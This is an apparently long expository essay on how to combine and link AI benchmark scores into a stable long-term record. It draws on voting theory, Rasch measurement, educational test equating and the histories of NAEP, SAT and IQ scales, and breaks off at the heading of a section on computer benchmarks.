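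AgentBench, a benchmark of eight tasks for AI agents, divides each task's scores by the average score on that task. If those averages stay fixed, adding systems doesn't change the order of the old ones, but recalculating the averages for a new set of systems could. OWE-Bench avoids this problem by fixing a baseline and a ceiling for each task in advance.

### Pooling batteries without using the scores

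Some evaluators prefer ordinal rules because they do not trust the units of test scores. Scoring rules are ordinal rules that give each system points for its place on each test and add them up. The Borda count, for example, gives 0 points for last place, 1 for the place above, and so on. Without ties, it produces the same order as win rates.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, apply voting theory to AI evaluation and credit Smith (1973) and Young (1975) with the main result on pooling, that all scoring rules satisfy the pooling condition. As with averages, this is because points from two batteries add up. Young also proved a converse about choosing winners. Among rules that treat all tests alike and all systems alike, and that always let a large enough majority of tests outweigh a small minority, only scoring rules guarantee that a system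 which wins on both batteries also wins on the combination.

Scoring rules can, however, pass over a system that beats every other one head to head. Condorcet thought such a system should always come first, and rules that guarantee this are Condorcet-consistent. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule with a definite outcome can combine this guarantee with agreement under pooling. Fifteen tests are enough to show the conflict:

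| Battery | Number of tests | Order |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | A, B, C |
| First | 2 | B, C, A |
| Second | 4 | A, C, B |
| Second | 3 | C, B, A |
| Second | 3 | B, A, C |

On the first battery, A beats both B and C by three tests to two, so a Condorcet-consistent rule puts A first. The Borda count puts B first, by 7 points to A's 6. On the second battery, the majorities form a cycle: A beats C by 7 tests to 3, C beats B by 7 to 3, and B beats A by 6 to 4.

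The Kemeny rule breaks such circles by choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest test results. On the second battery, the order A, C, B contradicts 3 + 3 + 6 = 12 results, and every other order contradicts at least 14. A therefore comes first on each battery. But on all 15 tests together, B beats both A and C by 8 to 7, so B comes first.

Young and Levenglick showed that the Kemeny rule satisfies a weaker form of agreement. If two batteries produce the same complete ranking, the combined battery produces it too, because a ranking with the fewest contradictions on each half also has the fewest in total. They proved that no other rule has this property while also following head-to-head majorities and treating all systems equally. The guarantee is of little use for a growing benchmark, since two large batteries will rarely produce the same complete ranking.

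### Ignoring duplicates

Nobody knows in advance which of 50 tests measure the same skill, and developers often release several versions of one system. Stability under copies is meant to keep this repetition from affecting the result. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with three systems, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in about 99% of games. When results are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of winning, every system averages 0. If a duplicate of C joins, B now beats two opponents and A loses to two, so B's average rises to 1.15 and A's falls to −1.15.

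Their remedy, Nash averaging, comes from game theory. Two players each choose a mixture of systems to try to beat the other's mixture. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their own mixture. A system's rating is its average result against the equilibrium mixture. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. In the example, each system gets a third of the weight. When C has a duplicate, the two copies get a sixth each, and all the ratings stay at 0.

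In the game for a battery of tests, one player chooses systems and the other chooses tests on which those systems do badly. If a test is duplicated, it and its copy split the original weight. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that adding exact copies never changes the ratings, so evaluators could include every test they have without removing redundant ones.

Nash averaging may, however, ignore most of the tests in a battery. When Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight game-playing systems on 54 Atari games, it gave weight to only four games, and four systems tied for first place. When the researchers added human scores and a player that moves at random, three of those four games lost all their weight, and one of the four leading systems dropped out of the tie. Nash averaging is therefore stable when copies are added, but not when new systems are added.

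On AgentBench, Nash averaging gave 86.5% of the weight to the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A reader who wants to know how systems do on ordinary work would find this ranking odd. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that users lose control of the weights and that the equilibrium can jump after a tiny change in the data. In one of their examples, a system's rating drops from 0 to −1.5 when a single number passes a threshold.

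Voting theory usually asks for less. It tries to neutralise duplicate candidates but counts every voter. With only two systems and no scores, all tests that favour A are copies of each other, so a rule that ignored duplicate tests would have to declare a draw when A won 99 tests and B won one. Among the rules that Lanctot and colleagues compare, several ignore duplicate systems, but none ignores duplicate tests. The table sets five of them beside the plain average:

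| Rule | When a new system joins | When a system has a duplicate | When two batteries agree | A system that beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of fixed scores | order stays | order stays | combination agrees | may not come first |
| Borda count | order can change | order can change | combination agrees | may not come first |
| Kemeny | order can change | order can change | combination can disagree | comes first |
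| Ranked pairs, Schulze | order can change | order stays | combination can disagree | comes first |
| Maximal lotteries | gives odds, not an order | odds stay | combination agrees | comes first |

Maximal lotteries avoid the impossibility results by returning probabilities instead of a ranking. They again use a game between two players who choose systems, but the winner's payoff is the number of tests by which their system leads. In the nine-test example, the solution gives system 1 a probability of 5/9, system 2 1/9 and system 3 3/9. The fourth system, which broke the tie in win rates, gets a probability of 0 and doesn't change the others. Lanctot and colleagues favour this rule and obtain a full ranking by removing the winners and repeating the procedure. But a probability of 5/9 doesn't measure how good a system is, so it would be of little use for measuring progress over several years.

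Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extended protection against copies to games with more than two players. Two players choose systems and a third chooses a task, with a reward for tasks that separate the two systems. The method finds an arrangement of choices that no player would want to leave, and rates each system by how much a player would lose on average by switching to it. On 18 tasks from LiveBench, four systems tied for first place, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The tie is defensible because each was particularly good at something different, but it doesn't tell people which system is best, which is what most of them want to learn from a leaderboard. The ratings also can't exceed 0, so better systems can show progress only by lowering the ratings of older ones.

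The protection against repeated tests does work in an experiment by Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They compared 17 systems on 500 prompts and then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Under Elo, the chess rating method, Gemini had lost its place near the top by the time they had added 250 copies. Under two equilibrium methods it stayed first even with 500. (Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers, so its first place is not good evidence of its quality.)

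Exact copies of a test are easy to find and delete. Tests that are merely similar are harder to handle because the mathematical guarantee no longer holds for them. Liu and colleagues report that their rankings deteriorated only gradually with near-copies, which is encouraging, but evaluators would still have to decide how similar two tests can be before they count as one.

### Results that follow a pattern

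Arrow's universality condition requires a ranking for every conceivable set of results. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) argue that real results follow patterns, and that some of these patterns remove the conflict. The voters in their study are different metrics on the same test, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, but the mathematics applies equally when the voters are tests.

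The best-known pattern is single-peakedness. It requires that one can place the systems along a line so that every metric has a favourite, and systems rank lower on that metric the further they are from the favourite in either direction. On the Human Aging questions from MMLU, three OpenAI systems fit this pattern:

| Metric | Order |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | GPT-3.5, GPT-4-0613, GPT-4-1106 |
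| Short output | GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-1106 |

The line runs from GPT-4-1106 through GPT-4-0613 to GPT-3.5. Each metric ranks a different model first, and GPT-4-0613, the middle model, ranks above each of the other two on two of the three metrics.

With an odd number of voters, single-peaked results always give a complete majority ranking with no circles. When the voters' favourites are lined up from left to right, the middle one beats any system to its left, because every voter whose favourite is in the middle or further right prefers it, and these voters are a majority. By the same argument, it beats any system to its right. Removing this winner leaves another single-peaked set of results, so repeating the step ranks all the systems.

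Each majority comparison involves only two systems, so adding a new system cannot reverse the order of existing ones. But the new system can break the pattern and create a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so there is no longer a complete ranking. A growing battery would therefore have to pass the check again after every addition.

Gordienko and colleagues tested the idea on HELM's results for the 57 subjects of MMLU. They combined 83 sets of systems with 42 sets of metrics, for a total of 3,486 settings. The results were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 settings (41%). They also tested two other patterns that prevent circles. In one, the systems always split into groups that every metric keeps apart. In the other, any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of systems. At least one of the three patterns held on every subject in 1,620 settings (46%).

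These figures flatter large leaderboards, because most of the sets contain only three to five systems. With three metrics, the share of single-peaked results falls quickly as the sets grow:

| Systems | Single-peaked results on MMLU | Single-peaked results if rankings were random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 11.0% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 22.6% | 0.004% |

Real results are far more orderly than random ones, but we could hardly assume that a leaderboard with dozens of systems would be single-peaked. When all the metrics were slightly different ways of marking the same answers, 411 of 415 settings were single-peaked, but there was little disagreement to resolve. When the metrics included running time or output length, only a third were. Breaking ties at random instead of alphabetically lowered the share of all settings that were single-peaked from 41% to 30%.

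The patterns guarantee a ranking without circles, but such a ranking can exist without them. On MMLU, majority comparisons gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases. In a collection of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning experiments, only four datasets fitted any of the patterns, but 40 had a consistent ranking and another 21 had one program that beat all the others. Gordienko and colleagues therefore recommend checking the majorities directly when none of the patterns fits. If no system beats all the others, evaluators can report the smallest group whose members each beat every system outside it.

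The same study shows how easily adding a system can reorder the others under rules based on ranks. For each MMLU subject, the researchers took the 15 most accurate systems, averaged their ranks on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more system. On 44 of the 57 subjects, they found an addition that reversed the order of at least two of the original 15. In high-school world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude dropped one place on speed and GPT-3.5 did not. A subject counts toward the 44 if any of the 105 pairs of systems changed order, and many of these reversals would matter less to readers than this one.

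### When a new test disagrees

Agreement under pooling guarantees that the order stays the same only if the systems rank in the same order on the new tests as on the old ones. If A leads on the old tests and B leads on the new ones, the order may change. It should be able to, because a rule that always kept the old order would give the new tests no influence. Adding a system is different because its results contain no direct evidence about whether A is better than B, although they may help expose a faulty test.

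With a plain average, evaluators can calculate the margin by which the lower-ranked of two systems must win a new test to overtake the other. If A leads B by an average of 2 points across 50 tests, B would have to win the next test by more than 100 points, which is impossible on a percentage scale. If A leads by only 0.2 points, a win by more than 10 points is enough. The best systems have nearly equal scores on saturated tests, so in an old battery the newest and hardest tests largely determine which system ranks first.

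The people who choose which tests to add have considerable power over the ranking. A set of hard legal questions and a set of hard programming tasks could both be reasonable additions, yet put different systems first. Evaluators can avoid picking the winner by committing to a selection before they see any results. But how much law and programming to include depends on what they want to measure, which no rule for combining results can determine.

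## Theory of a common scale for different tests

Even after evaluators agree on how much law and programming a battery should contain, they still have to decide what a point on each test is worth. Computer engineers ran into this problem early, because they time machines on programs of very different lengths. Suppose two machines run two programs:

| | Machine X | Machine Y |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 s | 10 s |
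| Program 2 | 100 s | 10 s |
| Total time | 101 s | 20 s |
| Average time relative to X | 1 | 5.05 |
| Average time relative to Y | 5.05 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 10 s | 10 s |

To keep long programs from dominating the average, engineers often divide each program's running time by a reference machine's time before averaging. Suppose machine Y takes 10 times as long as machine X on one program and 0.1 times as long on another. With X as the reference, Y's relative times average 5.05, so Y looks about five times slower. Switching the reference to Y gives X the same average, so X now looks about five times slower.

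Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. With this mean, the machines tie under either reference. No other reasonable average M has this property. Suppose dividing by a reference before averaging must give the same result as dividing afterwards. Then M(a, b) × M(c, d) = M(ac, bd), so M(a, b) × M(b, a) = M(ab, ab). The average of two equal numbers should be that number, so the right-hand side is ab. The order of the programs shouldn't matter, so M(a, b) = M(b, a), and therefore M(a, b) = √(ab).

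Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, called this measure consistent but "consistently wrong". Y is the better choice for anyone who has to run both programs, because it finishes them in a fifth of the time. Smith recommended adding up the times first and choosing a reference afterwards. Adding works for times because the total matters to the user, but the sum of percentages on a law test and a programming test isn't an amount of anything.

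The tie between X and Y also depends entirely on the choice of programs. X is ten times faster on one program and ten times slower on the other, so adding a third program of either kind would break the tie. A growing test battery needs a comparison that stays the same whichever items it contains.

### Comparing systems without depending on the items

In 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how the reading of 125 former pupils with reading difficulties had developed. The pupils had read harder texts as they improved, so their error counts were not directly comparable. The statistician Georg Rasch had about 500 schoolchildren read two or three of the texts each. Their error counts on neighbouring texts were roughly proportional, so he could treat a pupil's expected number of errors on a text as the pupil's weakness multiplied by the text's difficulty.

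Rasch (1977), in *On Specific Objectivity*, turned this into a general requirement that a comparison between two people should not depend on which items they answered or on who else took part. He called this property specific objectivity because it holds only for a specified set of people and items.

The logistic curve has this property if all items have the same slope. With a slope of 1, the odds of success are exp(ability − difficulty). Suppose systems A and C attempt the same item and exactly one of them solves it. The odds that it was A are

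exp(A's ability − difficulty) / exp(C's ability − difficulty) = exp(A's ability − C's ability)

If A is one unit above C, A wins 73% of the items that only one of them gets right, whether those items are easy or hard, because difficulty cancels out. Difficulty affects only how often such a split occurs.

With unequal slopes, the odds become exp(slope × difference in ability). A would win 62% of the split items with a slope of 0.5 and 88% of those with a slope of 2, so the size of A's lead now depends on the items. Which of two items is easier can also depend on the system. If two items have difficulty 0 but slopes of 2 and 0.5, a system of ability 1 solves the steeper item 88% of the time and the other 62%, while a system of ability −1 solves the steeper item 12% of the time and the other 38%.

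Evaluators can correct for known slopes, but they have to estimate the slopes from the results of particular systems. Moses (2025) explains in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a survey of methods in educational testing, that when slopes are equal, the number of correct answers contains everything the test reveals about ability. When slopes differ, the best estimate gives more weight to steep items, so two systems with the same number of correct answers can get different ability estimates. A model with equal slopes rarely fits real results as well as one with unequal slopes, and deleting the items that don't fit narrows what the test measures. Ho and colleagues let each benchmark have its own slope, giving up specific objectivity for a closer fit.

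Rasch also proved a theorem about outcomes without randomness. Suppose a single number describes each object, each test and each outcome. Objects can be compared independently of the test exactly when these numbers can be relabelled so that the outcome is the sum of an object part and a test part. The relabelled numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The pressure of a gas satisfies this condition, because its logarithm is the logarithm of the temperature minus that of the volume, plus a constant. The times of X and Y don't satisfy it. If each time were a program's length divided by a machine's speed, the ratio between the machines' times would be the same on both programs, but it differs.

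### Why separate tests need links

Researchers who fit the logistic curve have to choose a zero and a unit, as with any interval scale, because shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change the predictions.

Suppose systems A and B took only test 1, while C and D took only test 2. If we add 5 to the abilities of C and D and to the difficulty of test 2, all the predicted scores stay the same, even though C may have moved from far below A to far above it. More data of the same kind would not help us rank A against C, because shifting one group relative to the other in this way never changes the fit.

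If one system takes both tests, one test's scale can no longer be shifted relative to the other's. If the tests can have different slopes, one scale can still be stretched around the shared system's position. Two shared systems of different ability fix both the shift and the stretch.

Shared systems are not always enough. In 1929 Ernst Zermelo, who wanted to rate chess players, published the exact condition for paired comparisons to have finite best-fitting ratings, and Lester Ford found it again in 1957. However we divide the players into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. If one group never loses to the other, raising all its ratings always improves the fit, so no finite ratings fit best.

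For tests, a solved item counts as a win for the system and a failed one as a win for the item. Suppose two old and two new systems take both an old and a new test:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old systems | 40% and 60% | 0% and 0% |
| New systems | 100% and 100% | 30% and 50% |

If new systems solve every old item and old systems fail every new item, the distance between the tests has no finite estimate, even when no results are missing. To estimate it, evaluators need some mixed results, such as an old system that solves a few new items or a new system that fails a few old ones.

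A perfect score on a single test causes the same problem. Each correct answer becomes more probable as the assumed ability rises, so an infinite ability fits best. For a score of zero, the estimate is minus infinity. A Bayesian method, which combines the results with a prior guess about the distribution of abilities, gives a finite estimate, but the guess largely determines its value. A perfect score on 35 items of equal difficulty shows, with 95% confidence, only that the system's ability is at least 2.4 units above the items' difficulty.

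### Working out a link

Suppose for simplicity that all the items in a test have the same difficulty and a slope of 1. If one system scores p₁ on test 1 and p₂ on test 2, its ability cancels and we get

difficulty of test 2 − difficulty of test 1 = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂/(1 − p₂))

A system that scores 88% on test 1 and 12% on test 2 has log-odds of about 2 and −2, so test 2 is 4 units harder. This answer becomes very sensitive when either score is close to 0% or 100%:

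| Score on test 1 | Log-odds | Change in the link if the score is half a point higher | Standard error from 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Five errors in the answer key of a 1,000-item test can lower a score from 99.5% to 99% and shift the new test by 0.70 units on the common scale. That is more than a year of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

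We can now estimate the missing result in the example with 100 easy and 100 hard items. C scored 98% on the easy items and 40% on the hard ones, so the hard items are about 4.3 units harder. A scored 95% on the easy items, so its expected score on the hard ones is 21%. But C failed only two easy items and A only five, so the 95% range for A's score runs from roughly 4% to 59%. The common scale allows a prediction that the percentages alone did not, but it cannot correct for imprecision in the data that link the two sets of items.

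If the new test is much harder than the old one, a test in between can help. The next table assumes that the two ends are 8 units apart, that every test has 100 items, and that each link rests on one system halfway between two neighbouring tests:

| Number of links | Linking system's scores on the two tests | Standard error over the whole distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% and 2% | 1.06 |
| 2 | 88% and 12% | 0.62 |
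| 3 | 79% and 21% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 73% and 27% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 62% and 38% | 0.83 |

A few moderate steps are better than one long one, but beyond three the extra links add more error than they remove.

A battery that keeps adding harder tests has no such optimum, because each new test adds another link. If every new test is 4 units harder than the last, the standard error is 0.44 units after one link, 0.87 after four and 1.31 after nine. The error grows with the square root of the number of links because the errors of the individual links are independent and partly cancel.

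Errors in the same direction add up across links. If the linking systems saw the older test's questions in training, their scores on it are too high, and the new test looks harder than it is. Overstating the new test's difficulty by 0.2 units at each link produces an error of 1.8 units after nine links, which would appear in the record as progress. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010), in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, warn that one faulty conversion can affect every test taker's score.

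Linking a new test to several old ones helps expose such errors. From 1994 to 2016, the makers of the SAT, an American college admissions test, linked each new form to four old ones. AI evaluators can do less of this because the best new systems score close to 100% on most older tests.

### What educational testers require

Testing companies that issue a new form every year use an adjustment called equating to make scores on different forms interchangeable. The strictest standard for equating is Frederic Lord's equity condition, which requires that test takers at every level of ability have no reason to prefer one form over another. Equal average scores don't guarantee this, because someone might prefer a form on which chance affects scores more. Lord showed that real tests, which always contain some random error, strictly meet the condition only if they were already interchangeable without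 adjustment, so testers treat equity as an ideal.

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, studied one of five requirements that they and others use to separate equating from weaker kinds of linking. The table applies all five to an AI battery whose new items are much harder than its old ones:

| Requirement | Meaning | Can the battery meet it? |
|---|---|---|
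| Same construct | both tests measure the same ability | only if harder items need more of the same skill |
| Equal reliability | both tests are equally precise | no |
| Symmetry | converting a score and converting it back returns the original | yes, except at 0% and 100% |
| Equity | it doesn't matter which test one takes | no |
| Population invariance | any group of test takers gives the same conversion | possibly, and evaluators can check |

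The tests fall far short of equal reliability. For a system whose ability equals the difficulty of the new items, 100 of them give a standard error of 0.2 units, while 100 items that are 4 units easier give 0.75. The tests therefore fail the equity requirement too, because the developer of a system slightly behind the leader should prefer the easy test, where luck is more likely to hide the gap. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a comment from followers of Rasch, notes that Lord did not require equal reliability and treats equal reliability as a convenience. The tests would still fail the equity requirement if equal reliability were not required.

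Predicting new scores from old ones by regression does not meet the symmetry requirement. Regression predictions lean towards the average, so predicting a new score from an old one and then predicting back does not return the original score. The linking formula avoids this problem because it works equally well in both directions.

Moses also requires equal testing conditions, which AI evaluators can provide. They would have to run the linking system with the same harness and budget on both tests, because scores can depend heavily on the harness, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Moses reports a long-standing rule that the shared items should number at least 20, or make up at least 20% of the test, and should be typical of both forms. Including enough shared items is easy, but no set of them can be typical of both forms if the new items are 4 units harder than the old ones.

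A battery that grows by adding harder tests is therefore closer to what educational testers call a vertical scale, which places tests for different school years on a single scale. The scores are comparable, but Moses notes that the growth such a scale shows depends on the methods used to build it, so two careful AI teams could report different rates of progress from the same results.

### Chojecki's formal batteries

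In *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space*, Chojecki (2025) tries to define mathematically when two test batteries count as the same. A battery has eight parts: the tasks, their grouping into families, a scoring rule and a pass mark for each task, a set of disturbances such as a redesigned web page, a set of random seeds, the probabilities for drawing all of these, and an account of resources such as time and money.

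A map from one battery to another sends each task in the first to a task in the second and keeps tasks of the same family together. It preserves the probabilities of seeds and disturbances but may change the units of the resources. It may also convert the scores on each task by any continuous, strictly increasing function, as long as the function turns every system's score on the first task into its exact score on the second. Two different algebra tests would fail this condition even if they were equally hard, because a system makes different chance errors on each. The maps are stricter in this respect than Lord's equity, which only requires the same distribution of scores.

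The permitted relabellings of scores preserve the order of systems on each task, but they can change the size of the differences and even the order of the averages. Suppose system A scores 90% and 10% on two tasks, and system B scores 45% on both, so A leads by 50% to 45% on average. Taking the square root of every score, which is a permitted relabelling, changes A's scores to 95% and 32% and both of B's to 67%, so B now leads by 67% to 63%.

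Chojecki requires an overall score to stay the same under every reversible map, but the proof for his example formula covers only maps that reorder tasks or rescale resources. Relabelling the scores would change the formula's result, so he replaces each score with its rank in a distribution of scores on that task. Relabelling doesn't change the ranks, but the definition leaves open whose scores form the distribution. They could come from the system's own repeated runs or from a group of systems, but neither choice gives a common unit. In the first case, every system's ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only the pass marks still carry information about its level. In the second, adding a system to the group can change every system's ranks.

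In this framework, adding items is a map that sends each old task to itself inside a larger battery. The map preserves the old results, but it is not reversible, so the rule about overall scores does not apply to it.

Chojecki's main theorem proves that two scoring methods agree on all batteries if they agree on a sufficiently dense collection of simple ones and their scores change only gradually from one battery to another. He concludes that good results on a large, varied panel can certify a system on tests it has never taken, with an error proportional to the distance between those tests and the panel. However, that distance includes the difference between the system's results on the panel and on the new tests, so evaluators would have to know how the system does on an untried battery before they could know that it is close to the panel. A much harder extension could be far from the panel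 even if its tasks look similar.

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) combines ten qualities, such as planning and memory, into an index using a weighted geometric mean. Each quality runs from 0 at a chosen baseline to 1 at a chosen target, and values outside that range are cut off, so the index has a maximum. A zero on any quality would make the whole index zero, so the companion paper on psychometric tests sets a small minimum value. If the ten qualities are weighted equally, one quality at a minimum of 0.01 multiplies the index by 0.63, and one at a minimum of 0.001 multiplies it by 0.50. The choice of minimum would matter whenever evaluators add a test that almost every system fails.

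The practical rules are more useful for a long record. They require at least five tasks per family, fixed resource accounting while a leaderboard is open, and saved copies of the test environment so that others can repeat old runs. Evaluators also recalibrate the battery when a set of reference systems no longer keeps roughly the same order. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki (2025) suggests choosing tests that are far apart in the space of batteries, but he analyses no data, so we don't yet know whether anyone can measure these distances for real benchmarks.

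### The unit comes from the curve

Linking two tests puts them on one scale, but the claim that equal distances on that scale mean equal gains comes from the logistic curve. We could replace every ability and difficulty with its exponential and write the chance of success as ability/(ability + difficulty). The predictions would be identical, so no test result can show which scale is right. But abilities of 0, 1 and 2 would become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so two equal steps would become steps of 1.7 and 4.7. The steady gain of 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues estimated would become growth of 73% a year.

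On the usual scale, each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on items with a slope of 1, whatever the starting point. This gives evaluators a common unit, and they can check whether the scale predicts new results. But a one-unit gain may take more effort, or be more useful, at some levels than at others.

The shape of the curve also matters, especially when a link spans a large difference in difficulty. Older work in psychometrics often used the cumulative normal curve (the running total of the bell curve) instead of the logistic curve. If we divide logistic units by 1.702, the two curves almost coincide in the middle, and few datasets would be enough to distinguish them there. If a system scores 88% on one test and 12% on another, the tests are 2.34 of these units apart on the logistic curve and 2.35 on the normal curve. If it scores 99.9% and 0.1%, the distances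 are 8.1 and 6.2.

Guessing distorts the bottom of the curve. A system that scores 30% on a test with four answer choices has log-odds of −0.85. But if it would get 25% by guessing, it may know only about 7% of the answers, which gives log-odds of −2.6. Ignoring guessing would make the new test look 1.8 units easier than it is.

### When one number is not enough

All these calculations assume that a single ability explains a system's results on both tests. Suppose one system is better at mathematics and another at programming:

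| | Mathematics test | Programming test | Resulting link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 88% | 50% | programming is 2 units harder |
| Programming specialist | 50% | 88% | programming is 2 units easier |

Averaging the links would make the tests appear equally difficult, which is wrong for both systems. A larger sample would make the average more precise but no more meaningful. If most of the linking systems came from a developer that concentrates on programming, the programming test would look easy. Later systems with other strengths would then seem to have lost ability.

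Disagreement of this kind violates population invariance, which evaluators can test. Dorans and Holland proposed a measure of how far the conversions for different groups of test takers depart from the overall conversion. AI evaluators could calculate a separate link for each developer, or for systems with and without long reasoning. If the links differ by more than chance would explain, the tests don't share a single scale for those systems.

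Correlation is a weaker check. Dorans recommended matching the scores of two different tests only if they correlate at 0.866 or more, the point at which knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. Two AI tests could easily meet this threshold on a collection of systems from GPT-2 to the latest, because the newest systems beat the oldest on almost everything. The same tests might still rank the current leaders in opposite orders.

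Evaluators can add more abilities to the statistical model, but each ability needs its own zero, its own unit and enough links between old and new tests. Evaluators also have to decide which direction represents mathematics and which represents programming, because rotating the axes can leave all the predictions unchanged. Moses cites measurement researcher Derek Briggs's view that vertical scales are plausible only for narrowly defined abilities. A long record of programming ability alone is therefore easier to defend than a record of everything AI systems can do.

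## Scales kept running for decades: school tests, computer speed and rating pools

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tracked US schoolchildren's reading and mathematics on two narrow scales for more than 50 years by testing national samples of pupils at fixed ages. On these scales, 13-year-olds in 2025 scored about the same in reading as those in 1971, and higher in mathematics than those in 1973. No AI benchmark supports comparisons over nearly as long a period.

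### A school test that changes as little as possible

NAEP began without scores. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) recounts that its founders planned to publish individual questions with the percentage of pupils who answered each one correctly. After the first reading and mathematics assessments, they released about half of the questions and wrote replacements. A released question could not be used again, which ended its record of results. Averages over groups of questions were hard to compare because the groups kept changing. By the early 1980s, few questions from the first assessments were still secret.

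The testing company Educational Testing Service (ETS) took over the assessment in 1983 and placed the questions on common scales using a version of the logistic curve. For mathematics, the scale fitted this way went back only to 1977–78. ETS extended it to 1972–73 by fitting a line to the log-odds of success on the questions used in both assessments. ETS had to leave out some of the old questions, so Haertel warns that the scales may not fully represent what the early tests covered.

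ETS also wanted to modernise the test, so it split NAEP in two. The main assessment follows changes in what schools teach, and around 1990 it changed so much that it needed new scales. The smaller long-term trend assessment kept the old content and procedures, including a tape recording that paced pupils through the questions. The two assessments show slightly different trends over the years they both cover.

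A test that stays the same becomes dated. The 1970 mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included calculating with a slide rule. NAEP ended its long-term science trend after 1999 because the questions were badly out of date and nobody knew how to write comparable replacements.

### The reading anomaly of 1986

The 1986 reading results nearly broke the continuity of NAEP's score record. Scores fell sharply from 1984 at ages 9 and 17 but rose slightly at age 13. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that apparently nothing like this had happened at NAEP in 18 years, and that NAEP had delayed the results by at least four months.

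Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control, which left the changes to the test itself. Messick (1985), in *The 1986 NAEP Design*, had announced a new definition of the age groups, a single testing period in spring instead of three during the year, and the inclusion of four subjects. The reading questions also appeared in a different order and among different material. Beaton and colleagues could not estimate the effect of any of these changes from their data. A panel of experts blamed the new design, as Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, but one member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, insisted that the decline was real.

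To settle the matter, NAEP ran an experiment in 1988. It gave one random sample of pupils the 1984 version of the test and a comparable sample the 1986 version, so that a difference between the groups would show the effect of changing the test. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* that most of the apparent fall probably came from asking the old questions in a new context. According to Education Week (1990), they still found a slight decline at all three ages, followed by a recovery in 1988. Chall was therefore partly right, and the apparent gain at age 13 was false.

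Their advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended counting new questions towards the trend only after NAEP has used them in two consecutive assessments. The case is uncomfortable for AI evaluators because NAEP had kept the questions and changed only what surrounded them, which is also what happens when an AI system is tested with a new harness.

NAEP has since handled necessary changes with bridge studies, in which similar groups take the old and new versions at the same time. When it updated the long-term trend procedures in 2003–04, scores on the two versions differed by only a few points. The National Assessment Governing Board (2026) planned further bridge studies for that year's change of testing devices in the main assessment.

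Such care costs money without producing anything new to announce. NAEP had postponed the long-term assessment twice by 2016, mainly for budget reasons, and K-12 Dive reported that cuts in 2025 eliminated the 2029 round. Michigan Public (2026) noted that, in the June 2026 report, 13-year-olds had lost most of the 21 points they gained in mathematics between 1978 and 2012. That report will be the last long-term one for some time.

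### Resetting the average: the SAT and IQ tests

The College Board set the scale of its SAT admissions test in 1941, with an average of 500 for that year's test takers. It used equating to keep later forms of the test on the same scale. By the early 1990s a much broader group of students took the test, and the average was in the 420s for the verbal part and around 480 for mathematics. Students could no longer tell from a 450 alone whether they were above average, because that score was above the verbal average but below the mathematics average.

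In 1995 the College Board "recentred" both scales so that a 1990 reference group averaged about 500. An old score of 500 became 580 in verbal and 520 in mathematics. The College Board published conversion tables, so old and new scores could still be compared. But the verbal scale lost some range at the top, because every old score from 730 upward became 800, the maximum.

Publishers reset IQ tests by defining 100 as the average score of a recent sample, so the average stays at 100 even if people answer more questions correctly than their parents did. The gain shows only when the same people take an old test and a new one. The political scientist James Flynn collected 73 studies of this kind in *The Mean IQ of Americans* (1984). People scored higher against the older norms, and Flynn chained the differences together to find a rise of 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 0.3 points a year.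 At that rate, someone who scores 100 on current norms would score about 106 on norms 20 years older.

It is less clear what the rise in scores reflects. Gains were large on abstract puzzles and small on vocabulary and arithmetic. Wicherts and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, examined five datasets and found that a rise in the underlying abilities alone could not explain the pattern. The chain of shared test takers measured how far scores had moved, but a 1932 score and a 1978 score did not mean quite the same thing.

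### Computer benchmarks that grow with the machine

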